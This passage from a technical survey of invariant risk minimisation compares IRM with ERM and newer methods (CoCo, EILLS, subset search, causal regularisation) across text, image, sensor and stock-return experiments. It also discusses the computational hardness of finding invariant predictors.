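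IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from ERM's 43.4% to 78.8%, and improved on ERM for every pair. For physicians and nurses, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 83.6%. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, IRM reached only 47.1%, worse than guessing but far better than ERM's 8.4%. IRM's advantage was larger on average for similar professions, mainly because ERM relied more on gender when the rest of the text was less informative.

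The experiment with actors' names in film reviews was less successful. At λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but *raised* it on positive reviews by 5.1, because the model had learned to use the name backwards for positive reviews. The two effects partly cancel when averaged, which makes raising λ from 10 to 100 appear to cut reliance on the names by two-thirds. Ignoring signs, the average effect was 14.7 points at λ = 10, 6.3 at λ = 75 and 10.0 at λ = 100, so the heaviest penalty did not produce the most invariant model.

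Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, studied shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A typical shortcut is to treat a negation word as a sign of contradiction. Their experiments began with synthetic data and a synthetic bias, then added a synthetic bias to a natural dataset, and finally used natural data with its own bias.

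In the natural settings, IRM improved on ERM only slightly. The models had difficulty learning the complex features needed to replace the shortcut. Results also depended on the random seed, the size of the dataset, how many examples contained the bias, and how strongly it predicted the label. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, IRM did better when the environments were built to differ in a known bias than when they were natural genres of text. So the poor results could come from environments that don't expose the shortcut, as well as from the complexity of language. The experiments don't isolate the number of covariates as a cause.

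Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tested 18 methods on text from two sources, such as two collections of clinical notes. In training, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. They tried 16 random settings for each method and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, where a group is one combination of source and label.

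| Task | ERM | IRM | Repeat rare examples | Discard common examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 83% | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Mortality from clinical notes | 37% | 40% | 47% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 51% | 51% | 58% | 61% |
| Average | 57% | 59% | 64% | 65% |

IRM's average gain of two points is small compared with the variation between runs. The two simple resampling methods did better by making the label equally common in both sources, which removes the shortcut from the training data. Like IRM, they can be used only when the source of each example is known.

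IRM's constraint may be a poor match for this problem. Suppose a word appears in 80% of positive texts and 20% of negative texts in every source. In a source where 20% of texts are positive, a text with this word is positive 50% of the time. In a source where 80% are positive, a text with the word is positive 94% of the time. If each source is an environment, the constraint would reject the word, even though people use it the same way in both. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes the same difficulty for tasks where the label generates the text, and avoids it by keeping the classes equally common in every environment. This kind of mismatch could make IRM fail even with a single covariate.

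### Photographs

DomainBed, the test suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, includes five datasets of photographs and other pictures as well as two versions of MNIST. IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when the researchers used test data to choose its settings. The table compares ERM and IRM on the other six datasets, under two of the selection rules described earlier.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM, IRM (training-environment validation) | ERM, IRM (test-environment validation) |
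|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0%, 97.9% | 98.1%, 97.9% |
| VLCS | Collection of photographs | 77.4%, 78.1% | 77.8%, 77.1% |
| PACS | Photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.7%, 84.4% | 87.1%, 84.6% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5%, 66.6% | 67.1%, 67.2% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 47.2%, 47.9% | 52.7%, 50.9% |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2%, 35.7% | 41.6%, 36.0% |

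Under test-environment validation, IRM averages 69.2% over all seven datasets and ERM 68.9%. IRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, without which it averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. Poor selection of λ is therefore unlikely to be the main problem on the other datasets, although the 20 random settings may have missed a good one.

Under training-environment validation, the difference between IRM and ERM on the five picture datasets ranges from a gain of 0.7 points for IRM to a loss of 5.5. All five use the same large network, ResNet-50, and images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, which is 150,528 inputs, so neither the network nor the number of inputs can explain why IRM does so much worse on some datasets than on others. On DomainNet, a method that gives more weight to environments with larger errors did even worse than IRM, at 33.7%, which suggests that the difficulty there is not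 specific to the invariance penalty.

IRM may also have little to correct in these datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, except in Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a dog is labelled as a dog in both a sketch and a photo. This is covariate shift, where IRM has no advantage over ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated this in the dialogue that ends their paper, where one character argues that people label images by looking at them, so the relationship between image and label is often stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding.

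ERM also performed better than in earlier work. With a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, it beat the best published results on four of the datasets by between 0.8 and 2 points. Augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by cropping them, changing their colours or turning them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features. Colour is a less useful cue for a network trained on the same cow in several shades, so augmentation can partly serve IRM's purpose without using the environments. None of the eight alternatives to ERM beat its average by more than one point under any selection rule.

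### Label noise

Clean labels may be another reason why ERM keeps up with IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested this by mislabelling some of the training texts before planting the word. The table gives accuracy in the reversed test environment, first for ERM and then for IRM at λ = 100.

| Wrong labels | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2%, 67.6% | 80.7%, 73.3% | 51.6%, 68.5% |
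| 10% | 24.8%, 67.1% | 64.5%, 78.2% | 35.0%, 71.6% |
| 20% | 11.2%, 67.2% | 41.0%, 80.2% | 14.9%, 73.3% |
| 25% | 6.1%, 67.2% | 30.9%, 80.5% | 7.5%, 73.8% |

On news topics, ERM was seven points better than IRM with clean labels and 50 points worse with 25% of the labels wrong. The number of covariates, the shortcut, the model and the number of environments were the same in both cases, so label noise alone can reverse the ranking.

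This happens because the planted word depends on the label *after* errors are introduced, so it predicts wrong labels as reliably as correct ones. The rest of the text can only predict the true label. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier using only the rest of the text would match just 75% of them, while the word remains as reliable as before. ERM therefore relies more on the word. Colored MNIST has the same design.

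Wrong labels can have a second effect in a large network, which has to memorise them to reach a low training loss. Memorising them can require smaller weights if the network relies on the shortcut than if it relies on invariant features. A heavy IRMv1 penalty discourages memorisation because it pushes very confident scores towards zero. Networks for photographs usually start from pretrained weights and need little further training, so they have less time to memorise wrong labels. ERM may therefore avoid a problem that IRM would have helped with.

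But label noise can't be the whole explanation. When researchers add wrong labels to standard photograph datasets, ERM and IRM lose similar amounts of accuracy, and IRM still rarely beats ERM. One likely reason is that these errors make both the bird and the background worse predictors of the label, since a mislabelled water bird still stands in front of water. In Colored MNIST and the text experiment, the noise makes only the invariant features less predictive.

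### Sensor data from drilling

*Domain Generalization for Time Series* (Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues, 2026) applied IRM to drilling data, with each well as an environment. A drill bit sometimes sticks and then spins free at several times its normal speed, which can damage the equipment. The task is to predict the severity of this motion, defined as the difference between the bit's highest and lowest speeds over a minute, divided by its average speed. The inputs are five surface measurements, such as torque and flow rate, taken once a second for 60 seconds, so d = 300.

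The training data came from six wells in four fields, and the test data came from three wells in two other fields. The model was a recurrent network, which processes the readings in time order. The table gives the error on each test well, using a measure that allows for small shifts in timing. The adversarial model is trained to produce features that a second network can't use to distinguish the wells.

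| Test well | Ordinary training | IRM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 |

IRM reduced the error by 12%, 7% and 7%, or about 8% on average, and the adversarial model reduced it by about 11%. The practical difference was larger for severe events. The ordinary model detected about 20% of them and usually rated the rest as moderate, while the improved models detected about 60%.

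This result is a modest success on real data with 300 inputs, six environments and an unknown number of spurious features. Yahia and colleagues didn't vary any of these numbers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the invariance penalty, because the IRM network had several layers between the recurrent part and the output that the ordinary network lacked. Yahia and colleagues chose the depth of the recurrent part to suit the adversarial model, and they tried only five penalty weights for IRM, from 0.01 to 1,000. The best was 1, far below the values used for Colored MNIST.

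The six training wells supplied about 526,000 one-minute sequences, but the sequences probably overlap, which would reduce the amount of independent data. One test well has 449,002 sequences, which would represent 312 days of continuous drilling if they didn't overlap.

Some of the remaining errors come from the measurements rather than from changes between wells. Data from the bit reach the surface after a varying delay, so they are hard to line up with the surface measurements, and some sequences are labelled with the wrong severity. Friction along the pipe can also prevent the surface sensors from detecting the bit's motion at all, and an invariance penalty can't recover information that is missing from the covariates.

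Yahia and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, on the first 10% of each test well's labelled data. They retrained only a few layers, which took about a minute and a half. With this small amount of new data, the ordinary model's errors fell to 0.110, 0.060 and 0.100, which beat IRM on two of the wells and matched it on the third.

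## Methods built for many covariates, and the limits on computation

IRMv1 worked with hundreds of inputs in some of the experiments above and failed with ten in others. Its penalty checks only one number per environment, so a better penalty might prevent some of the failures. Others may come from the task itself, which no change of penalty would fix. Comparing IRMv1 with methods that extract more information from the same data helps to distinguish these causes, as do proofs about what any method can compute in a reasonable time.

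### One equation per covariate

Yin and colleagues designed constrained causal optimisation (CoCo), a stricter method related to IRMv1. If we knew which covariates were causes, we could fix the coefficients of all the others at zero and fit the causes' coefficients by least squares. Let g_j be the gradient of the risk with respect to the coefficient v_j. At the solution, g_j would be zero for every cause and v_j would be zero for every other covariate. The product v_j·g_j would therefore be zero for every covariate, and we can check this condition without knowing which covariates are causes.

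For one environment, the two penalties are:

CoCo: ‖∇R(v)∘v‖ = √(v₁²g₁² + v₂²g₂² + … + v_d²g_d²)

IRMv1: (∇R(v)·v)² = (v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + v_dg_d)²

The symbol ∘ stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry. IRMv1 adds the products before squaring, so positive and negative products can cancel. CoCo squares them first, so its penalty is zero only if all d products are zero. Any predictor with zero penalty under CoCo also has zero penalty under IRMv1, but the reverse is false.

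CoCo multiplies each coefficient by the derivative of the risk with respect to it, and the product is zero only if one of the two is zero. We can therefore find every solution in one environment by choosing a subset of covariates, setting the other coefficients to zero, and regressing the outcome on the subset. Each subset gives one solution (if no covariate is an exact linear combination of others), so there are at most 2^d. In the two-variable example with σ² = 10, the solutions are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0.952) and (0.09, 0.91), whereas IRMv1's solutions form the whole ellipse through these four points. The last two points change at σ² = 20, so only the zero predictor and the correct one solve both environments. In the earlier case with three covariates, CoCo likewise reduces IRMv1's two closed curves to two points.

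Invariant causal prediction tests all 2^d subsets of the d covariates one by one. Methods that use gradient descent instead still have to choose among these subsets, which are now the zeros of a continuous function, and they may settle near a subset that almost fits every environment.

The zero predictor also remains a solution, and Yin and colleagues offer two ways to exclude it. If the user knows that one covariate is unrelated to the noise in the outcome, CoCo can require the gradient for that covariate to be zero whatever its coefficient is. Otherwise, the user can add the risk to the objective with a small weight and reduce that weight during training, though the coefficients can collapse to zero if the weight is too small, and too large a weight brings back ERM.

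They tested the first version on five linear problems with two to four covariates and two environments. The table gives the average error in the coefficients. The fourth column shows the results of a method that also used the known covariate but, like IRMv1, added the products before squaring them. A mediator passes on the influence of another cause, and a confounder influences both the outcome and another covariate.

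| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | Products added first | CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 0.31 | 2.12 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| Mediator | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Confounder and mediator | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Confounder and unobserved mediator | 0.19 | 2.17 | 1.31 | 0.01 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The extra information about one covariate accounts for most of CoCo's advantage over IRMv1 only in the last problem. The separate equations matter much more in the first and fourth. These problems are tiny, so IRMv1's failures on them come from its penalty, not from high dimension.

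Yin and colleagues also trained neural networks with the second version of CoCo. The table gives accuracy in new environments.

| Task | Inputs | Training environments | ERM | IRM | CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated classes | 8 | 5 | 51.0% | 75.9% | 91.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 392 | 2 | 31.1% | 46.5% | 74.7% |
| Coyotes and raccoons | 512 | 2 | 58.4% | 84.9% | 85.2% |

IRM came closest to CoCo on the task with the most inputs, which were features a pretrained network extracted from wildlife photographs. The gap on Colored MNIST is probably exaggerated. IRM's accuracy rose early in training and then fell, and this experiment trained for far longer than the 501 steps Arjovsky and colleagues used to reach 66.9%. CoCo's settings were also chosen using an extra environment in which colour was unrelated to the label, while IRM kept its published settings except for a lower learning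 rate.

It is less clear how many environments CoCo needs. Yin and colleagues give a check that, if passed, guarantees the right coefficients for the known covariates. With only one known covariate, passing requires at least as many environments as there are covariates (d), because each environment adds one row to a matrix that must have rank d. With exactly d environments, three of the five linear problems passed, but the mediator problem and the confounder-and-mediator problem failed. CoCo was still accurate in all five with two environments, so the check is much stricter than necessary.

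### A penalty that small coefficients cannot escape

Because CoCo multiplies each gradient by the coefficient, it barely penalises a tiny weight on a spurious covariate. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, removed this loophole with a method called EILLS. It minimises

Σ_e R_e(v) + γ · Σ_j 1{v_j ≠ 0} · Σ_e (E_e[(Y − v·x)·x_j])²,

where γ is the penalty weight and 1{v_j ≠ 0} is a switch that equals 1 if the predictor uses covariate j and 0 if it doesn't. The expectation measures how far the prediction error is related to x_j. It is zero when changing the coefficient of x_j slightly would not lower the risk. EILLS therefore pushes every covariate in use to be unrelated to the error in every environment, and ignores the covariates that the predictor leaves out.

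In the two-variable example, the penalty is zero for (1, 0) but jumps to about 500γ if X2 is given even a tiny weight. When γ exceeds about 158, the predictor that minimises the objective is exactly (1, 0). IRMv1 removes X2 completely only as λ tends to infinity.

Fan and colleagues prove that EILLS identifies the right coefficients, for a large enough γ, under one main condition. If any set of covariates includes one that is related to the noise in the outcome, on average over the environments, then regressions on that set must have different coefficients in at least two environments. Two environments can be enough to meet this condition, whatever d is.

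With finite data, EILLS reaches the same rate of error as ordinary linear regression, so searching for invariance does not in itself require vastly more data. Fan and colleagues also show that, with a penalty on the number of covariates it uses, EILLS can select the right ones even when there are more covariates than examples.

The objective is hard to minimise because gradient descent can't handle a switch that jumps between 0 and 1. For any fixed subset of the d covariates, the objective is quadratic and has an explicit minimum, so the exact method solves one small problem for each of the 2^d subsets. A neural version from the same research group, called FAIR, uses random switches that gradient methods can train, much as SparseIRM does, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

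### Comparing covariances

Another repair uses information that IRM's constraint discards. One version of *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* needs only two environments in the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because it uses the covariances within each class instead of the means.

Suppose the covariates are a linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features. Among examples with the same label, the covariance matrix of the covariates has one part from the invariant features, which is the same in every environment, and one from the spurious features, which is proportional to their variance σ_e². Subtracting one environment's matrix from the other's removes the first part:

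difference = (σ₁² − σ₂²) · BBᵀ,

where the columns of B show how each spurious feature enters the covariates. For a score w·x, multiplying this matrix by w on both sides gives (σ₁² − σ₂²)·|Bᵀw|². The last factor is a sum of d_e squares, so it is zero only if the score ignores every spurious feature. One can find all such scores with a standard matrix calculation and then train an ordinary classifier on them.

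The means do not affect the covariances, which measure spread around the mean. With 100 spurious features whose means and variances all change, IRM could need 102 environments, while this method needs two. Both methods receive the same data, so this part of the difficulty comes from IRM itself.

The method requires assumptions that IRM doesn't make. The variance of the spurious features must differ between the two environments, or the matrices are equal and the method learns nothing. The invariant features must also keep the same covariance within each class. If one hospital's patients varied more in age than another's, the method could discard age as spurious, whereas IRM allows the distribution of an invariant feature to change. The covariance matrices are also hard to estimate, since each has 500,500 distinct entries when there are 1,000 covariates. With limited data, no direction has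 an estimated difference in variance of exactly zero, so the user has to decide how many directions to keep.

### Why no fast method can always succeed

EILLS is accurate but slow. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that almost certainly no fast algorithm can give the same answers in general. They consider linear regression in two environments, with all variances and covariances known exactly. The task is only to decide whether some subset of the covariates has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments.

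They show that this problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm here means one whose running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as d³, rather than like 2^d. If an NP-hard problem had a fast algorithm, so would a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and circuit design for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

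The proof translates logic puzzles into regression problems. A puzzle consists of k clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. A clause with three different variables can be satisfied in seven ways. The translation creates one covariate for each way of satisfying each clause, plus one extra, so the number of covariates is d = 7k + 1.

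In the first environment, the covariates are uncorrelated and each has a coefficient of 1 in any subset that contains it. An invariant subset must therefore also have coefficients of 1 in the second environment. Gu and colleagues choose the second environment's covariances so that the coefficients are all 1 only if the subset contains the extra covariate and one covariate from each clause, with no contradictions between them.

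With a single clause, there are eight covariates. In the second environment, each has a variance of 40 and a covariance of 40.5 with the outcome. The first seven have a covariance of 1 with one another and 0.5 with the eighth. Coefficients of 1 are correct only if, for each chosen covariate, its variance and its covariances with the other chosen ones add up to 40.5.

| Chosen covariates | Total for a chosen covariate from the first seven | Invariant? |
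|---|---|---|
| One of the first seven, without the eighth | 40 | No |
| One of the first seven, with the eighth | 40.5 | Yes |
| Two of the first seven, with the eighth | 41.5 | No |

Exactly seven subsets are invariant, one for each way of satisfying the clause. A puzzle with 100 clauses becomes a regression problem with 701 covariates, and finding an invariant subset solves the puzzle.

The problem stays hard even when there is at most one non-trivial invariant solution, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to choose among many. It also stays hard when each covariate is correlated with only a few others. Finding an approximate answer is hard too, because a fast algorithm that always came reasonably close to an invariant predictor would also solve the logic puzzles.

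Gu and colleagues contrast this with ordinary regression, where choosing a few relevant covariates out of many is also hard to do exactly, but the Lasso quickly finds predictors with reasonably low error. They conclude that, without prior assumptions, searching for invariance is fundamentally harder than searching for associations.

### What the theorem leaves open

In this theorem, there are only two environments and the data are unlimited. The problem is hard because of the number of covariates, d, which does not appear in the thresholds of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

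But NP-hardness describes only the worst case. The proof encodes a puzzle by setting hundreds of covariances to precise values, and it doesn't show how often anything similar occurs in medical records or economic data. NP-hardness also doesn't imply that the problem is hard for a fixed, small number of covariates. With 15 covariates, a computer can try all 32,768 subsets.

Extra assumptions can also make the problem easy. The covariance method above runs quickly because its Gaussian model determines the form of the difference between two environments.

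The theorem also doesn't directly explain IRM's failures, because it concerns subsets of covariates, while linear IRM accepts any weighted mixture of them. With two environments and three or more covariates, as in the earlier three-covariate case, a non-zero predictor with zero penalty almost always exists, so deciding whether there is one is trivial for IRMv1. IRMv1 avoids the hard search by accepting many predictors that a subset method would reject, most of which are useless.

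### Penalties from small subsets

Gu and colleagues also propose a method that is fast if the data meet one extra condition. It minimises the pooled squared error plus

γ · Σ_j w_k(j) · |v_j|,

which is a Lasso penalty with a separate weight for each covariate. To compute w_k(j), the method goes through every subset that contains covariate j and has at most k members. It measures how much the regression on each subset changes between environments and takes the smallest value. If covariate j belongs to some small invariant subset, its weight is zero and the method doesn't penalise it.

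The extra condition is that every cause belongs to an invariant subset of at most k covariates. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + noise, where both causes have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.2 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Regressing Y on either cause alone gives a coefficient of 1.2 in the first environment and 1.6 in the second, so both causes look unstable at k = 1. At k = 2, the method also regresses Y on the pair, which gives coefficients of 1 and 1 in both environments, so it leaves both causes unpenalised.

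If the causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, k = 1 is enough. Setting k to the number of causes always meets the condition, but can again require searching an enormous number of subsets. With 100 covariates, there are 5,050 subsets of at most two, 166,750 of at most three, and about 10³⁰ of any size.

When this condition and the one for EILLS both hold, the method recovers the causal coefficients exactly if γ is large enough. A smaller γ gives a compromise between those coefficients and the pooled least-squares fit, which can be useful if the spurious relationships will probably weaken but not reverse. If the condition fails, the method penalises some of the true causes and cannot detect this without trying larger subsets.

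Gu and colleagues tried k = 2 on daily stock returns. They predicted the return of one property company from 199 covariates, which were the other 99 companies' returns that day and all 100 companies' returns the day before. The two training environments were 100-day periods. In each of 100 trials, they trained on a random 90 days from each period, so there were more covariates than training examples.

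Their method reduced squared error, compared with always predicting zero, by 13% for American Tower and 5% for Simon Property Group in the worst of four later periods. By the same measure, the best of the four rival methods achieved a 5% reduction for American Tower, and all four did worse than predicting zero for Simon Property Group. These gains are small in absolute terms, and the comparison did not include IRM.

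### Searching subsets without trying them all

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues returned to the full search over subsets but used an optimisation technique that can skip most of them. Each covariate has a switch, which is 1 if the model uses the covariate and 0 otherwise. The method minimises the pooled squared error plus two penalties, one on the number of covariates in use and one on differences between environments in the regression coefficients and squared errors.

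The search works as follows:

1. Allow the switches to take any value between 0 and 1. The problem is then convex, so the solver can find its minimum reliably. No real subset can have a lower objective than this minimum.
2. Fix one switch at 0 in one branch of the search and at 1 in the other, and compute the same kind of lower bound for each branch.
3. If the bound for a branch is no better than the best subset found so far, discard the whole branch.
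4. Continue until no branch remains, or until the best subset is provably close enough to the optimum.

This is called mixed-integer programming. It doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the solver may still have to visit exponentially many branches in the worst case. If the solver stops early, it gives a bound on how far its answer is from the best one.

Comparing squared errors as well as coefficients can expose more spurious covariates. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a covariate that is an effect of the outcome has a coefficient of exactly 1/2 in both environments. A method that compares only coefficients would classify it as invariant, even though its squared error is 1 in one environment and 1.5 in the other.

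However, like the earlier penalty on differences in risk, this comparison is valid only if the noise in the outcome never changes. In the two-variable example, that noise doubles. With both parts of the penalty equally weighted, the invariance penalty is 100 for X1 alone, 0.0056 for X1 and X2 together, and 0.0011 for X2 alone. The method would therefore choose X2, the spurious covariate, even though IRM solves this problem.

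When its assumptions hold, the method recovers exactly the right causes with probability at least 1 − 7/d. The number of examples it needs in each environment grows roughly in proportion to the number of covariates it may select times log d.

Zhang and colleagues compared the exact search with a shortcut that flips one switch at a time as long as this improves the objective. They tested 10 to 50 covariates in three environments of 200 examples each, and limited the exact search to 180 seconds. The two methods were almost equally accurate. The exact search slowed rapidly as d rose, while the shortcut remained much faster.

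The main comparison used the shortcut, with 5 to 100 covariates, ten environments and 500 examples in each. The number of causes rose with the number of covariates, from 2 to 26, and the mechanisms behind the covariates changed completely from one environment to the next. As the number of covariates increased, the new method recovered the causes substantially more accurately than the seven others. It was also the fastest method below 50 covariates, and beyond that it took about as long as most of the others.

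The rivals struggled for different reasons:

| Method | Handicap in this comparison |
|---|---|
| EILLS | Could search only the 15 most promising covariates, so it could not find all the causes from d = 40 |
| Invariant causal prediction and Bayesian invariant prediction | Could search only 10, so they could not find all the causes from d = 30 |
| Causal Dantzig and NegDRO | Assume that environments differ only through shifts in the noise |
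| CoCo and IRM | Estimate coefficients but do not select covariates |

The comparison is weaker evidence about IRM than about the methods that search subsets. Zhang and colleagues tuned their own method by leaving out one environment at a time, but ran IRM with a single penalty weight of 10 for 500 steps. IRM depends heavily on its settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The results for 100 covariates come from the shortcut, so they lack the exact search's guarantee.

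A physical experiment gave similar results with fewer covariates. In a computer-controlled light tunnel, a lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters, and the outcome is the infrared light measured behind them. Five of the 11 covariates are causes: the lamp's three colour settings and the angles of the two filters. With more environments, the shortcut best balanced finding causes against avoiding false ones. EILLS came close but selected many more false causes. FAIR found no causes, even after 10,000 steps and more than 1,000 seconds, possibly because its random switches are hard to train.

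Zhang and colleagues also offer a more cautious procedure for when the environments don't identify all the causes. For each covariate, it finds the most stable subset that leaves that covariate out. If this subset is clearly unstable, every invariant subset must contain the covariate, so the covariate is a cause. With d covariates, this requires d searches instead of 2^d tests. With ten covariates, the procedure found more true causes than invariant causal prediction while keeping false ones below the 5% target.

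### Replacing the search with a formula

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, published in November, avoid subsets altogether. They take two environments and look for coefficients v such that

E₁[x·(Y − v·x)] = E₂[x·(Y − v·x)].

Each covariate must be related to the prediction error to the same extent in both environments. CoCo and EILLS require this relationship to be zero for the covariates in use. Here it only has to stay the same, so the method can tolerate some hidden common causes. The condition is a set of d linear equations in d unknowns:

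(G₁ − G₂)v = Z₁ − Z₂,

where G_e contains the average products of the covariates with one another, and Z_e their average products with the outcome. If the matrix on the left has full rank, there is one solution.

The difference between the two risks is flat at the solution of the equations, but it may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Berarducci and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every downward curvature, which turns the difference into a bowl with its lowest point at the solution. They add this bowl to the pooled risk with a weight γ. At γ = 0 the minimum is the pooled least-squares fit, and as γ grows it moves towards the solution. Finding the minimum for each γ means solving a single system of linear equations. With 1,000 covariates this takes about a billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

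The limit is a causal predictor only under further assumptions. In particular, the causal predictor's errors must have the same relationship to the covariates in both environments. The table shows the method's results on the four versions of the two-variable problem on which IRMv1 had mixed success earlier. The causal predictor is (1, 0) in all four.

| What doubles in the second environment | IRMv1 for large λ | Causal regularisation for large γ |
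|---|---|---|
| Variance of X1 and noise in Y | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Noise in X2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Variance of X1 only | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| Noise in Y only | (−0.11, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the first and last rows, the noise in Y changes, which also changes the relationship between X2 and the causal predictor's error. The assumption then fails, and the method relies entirely on the spurious covariate.

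For some purposes that is the right choice. If future environments differ only in σ², predicting Y from X2 always gives a squared error of 1, while predicting it from X1 gives σ², which could be 1,000. Berarducci and colleagues prove that their objective equals the worst risk over all distributions whose averages of squares and products stay within a bound. This bound starts from the pooled training data and extends in the directions in which the two environments differ, by an amount that depends on γ. The guarantee requires neither a causal model nor a linear true relationship, but it does not cover disturbances to X2 of a kind not seen in either training environment.

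The formula also depends on how many ways the environments differ. In the third row, only the variance of X1 changes, so the two equations reduce to one, a + b = 1, and the pooled risk determines which of its solutions is chosen. Similarly, if two environments with 1,000 covariates differed only in the variance of one of the covariates' causes, the computation would still take seconds, but there would be only one equation for 1,000 coefficients.
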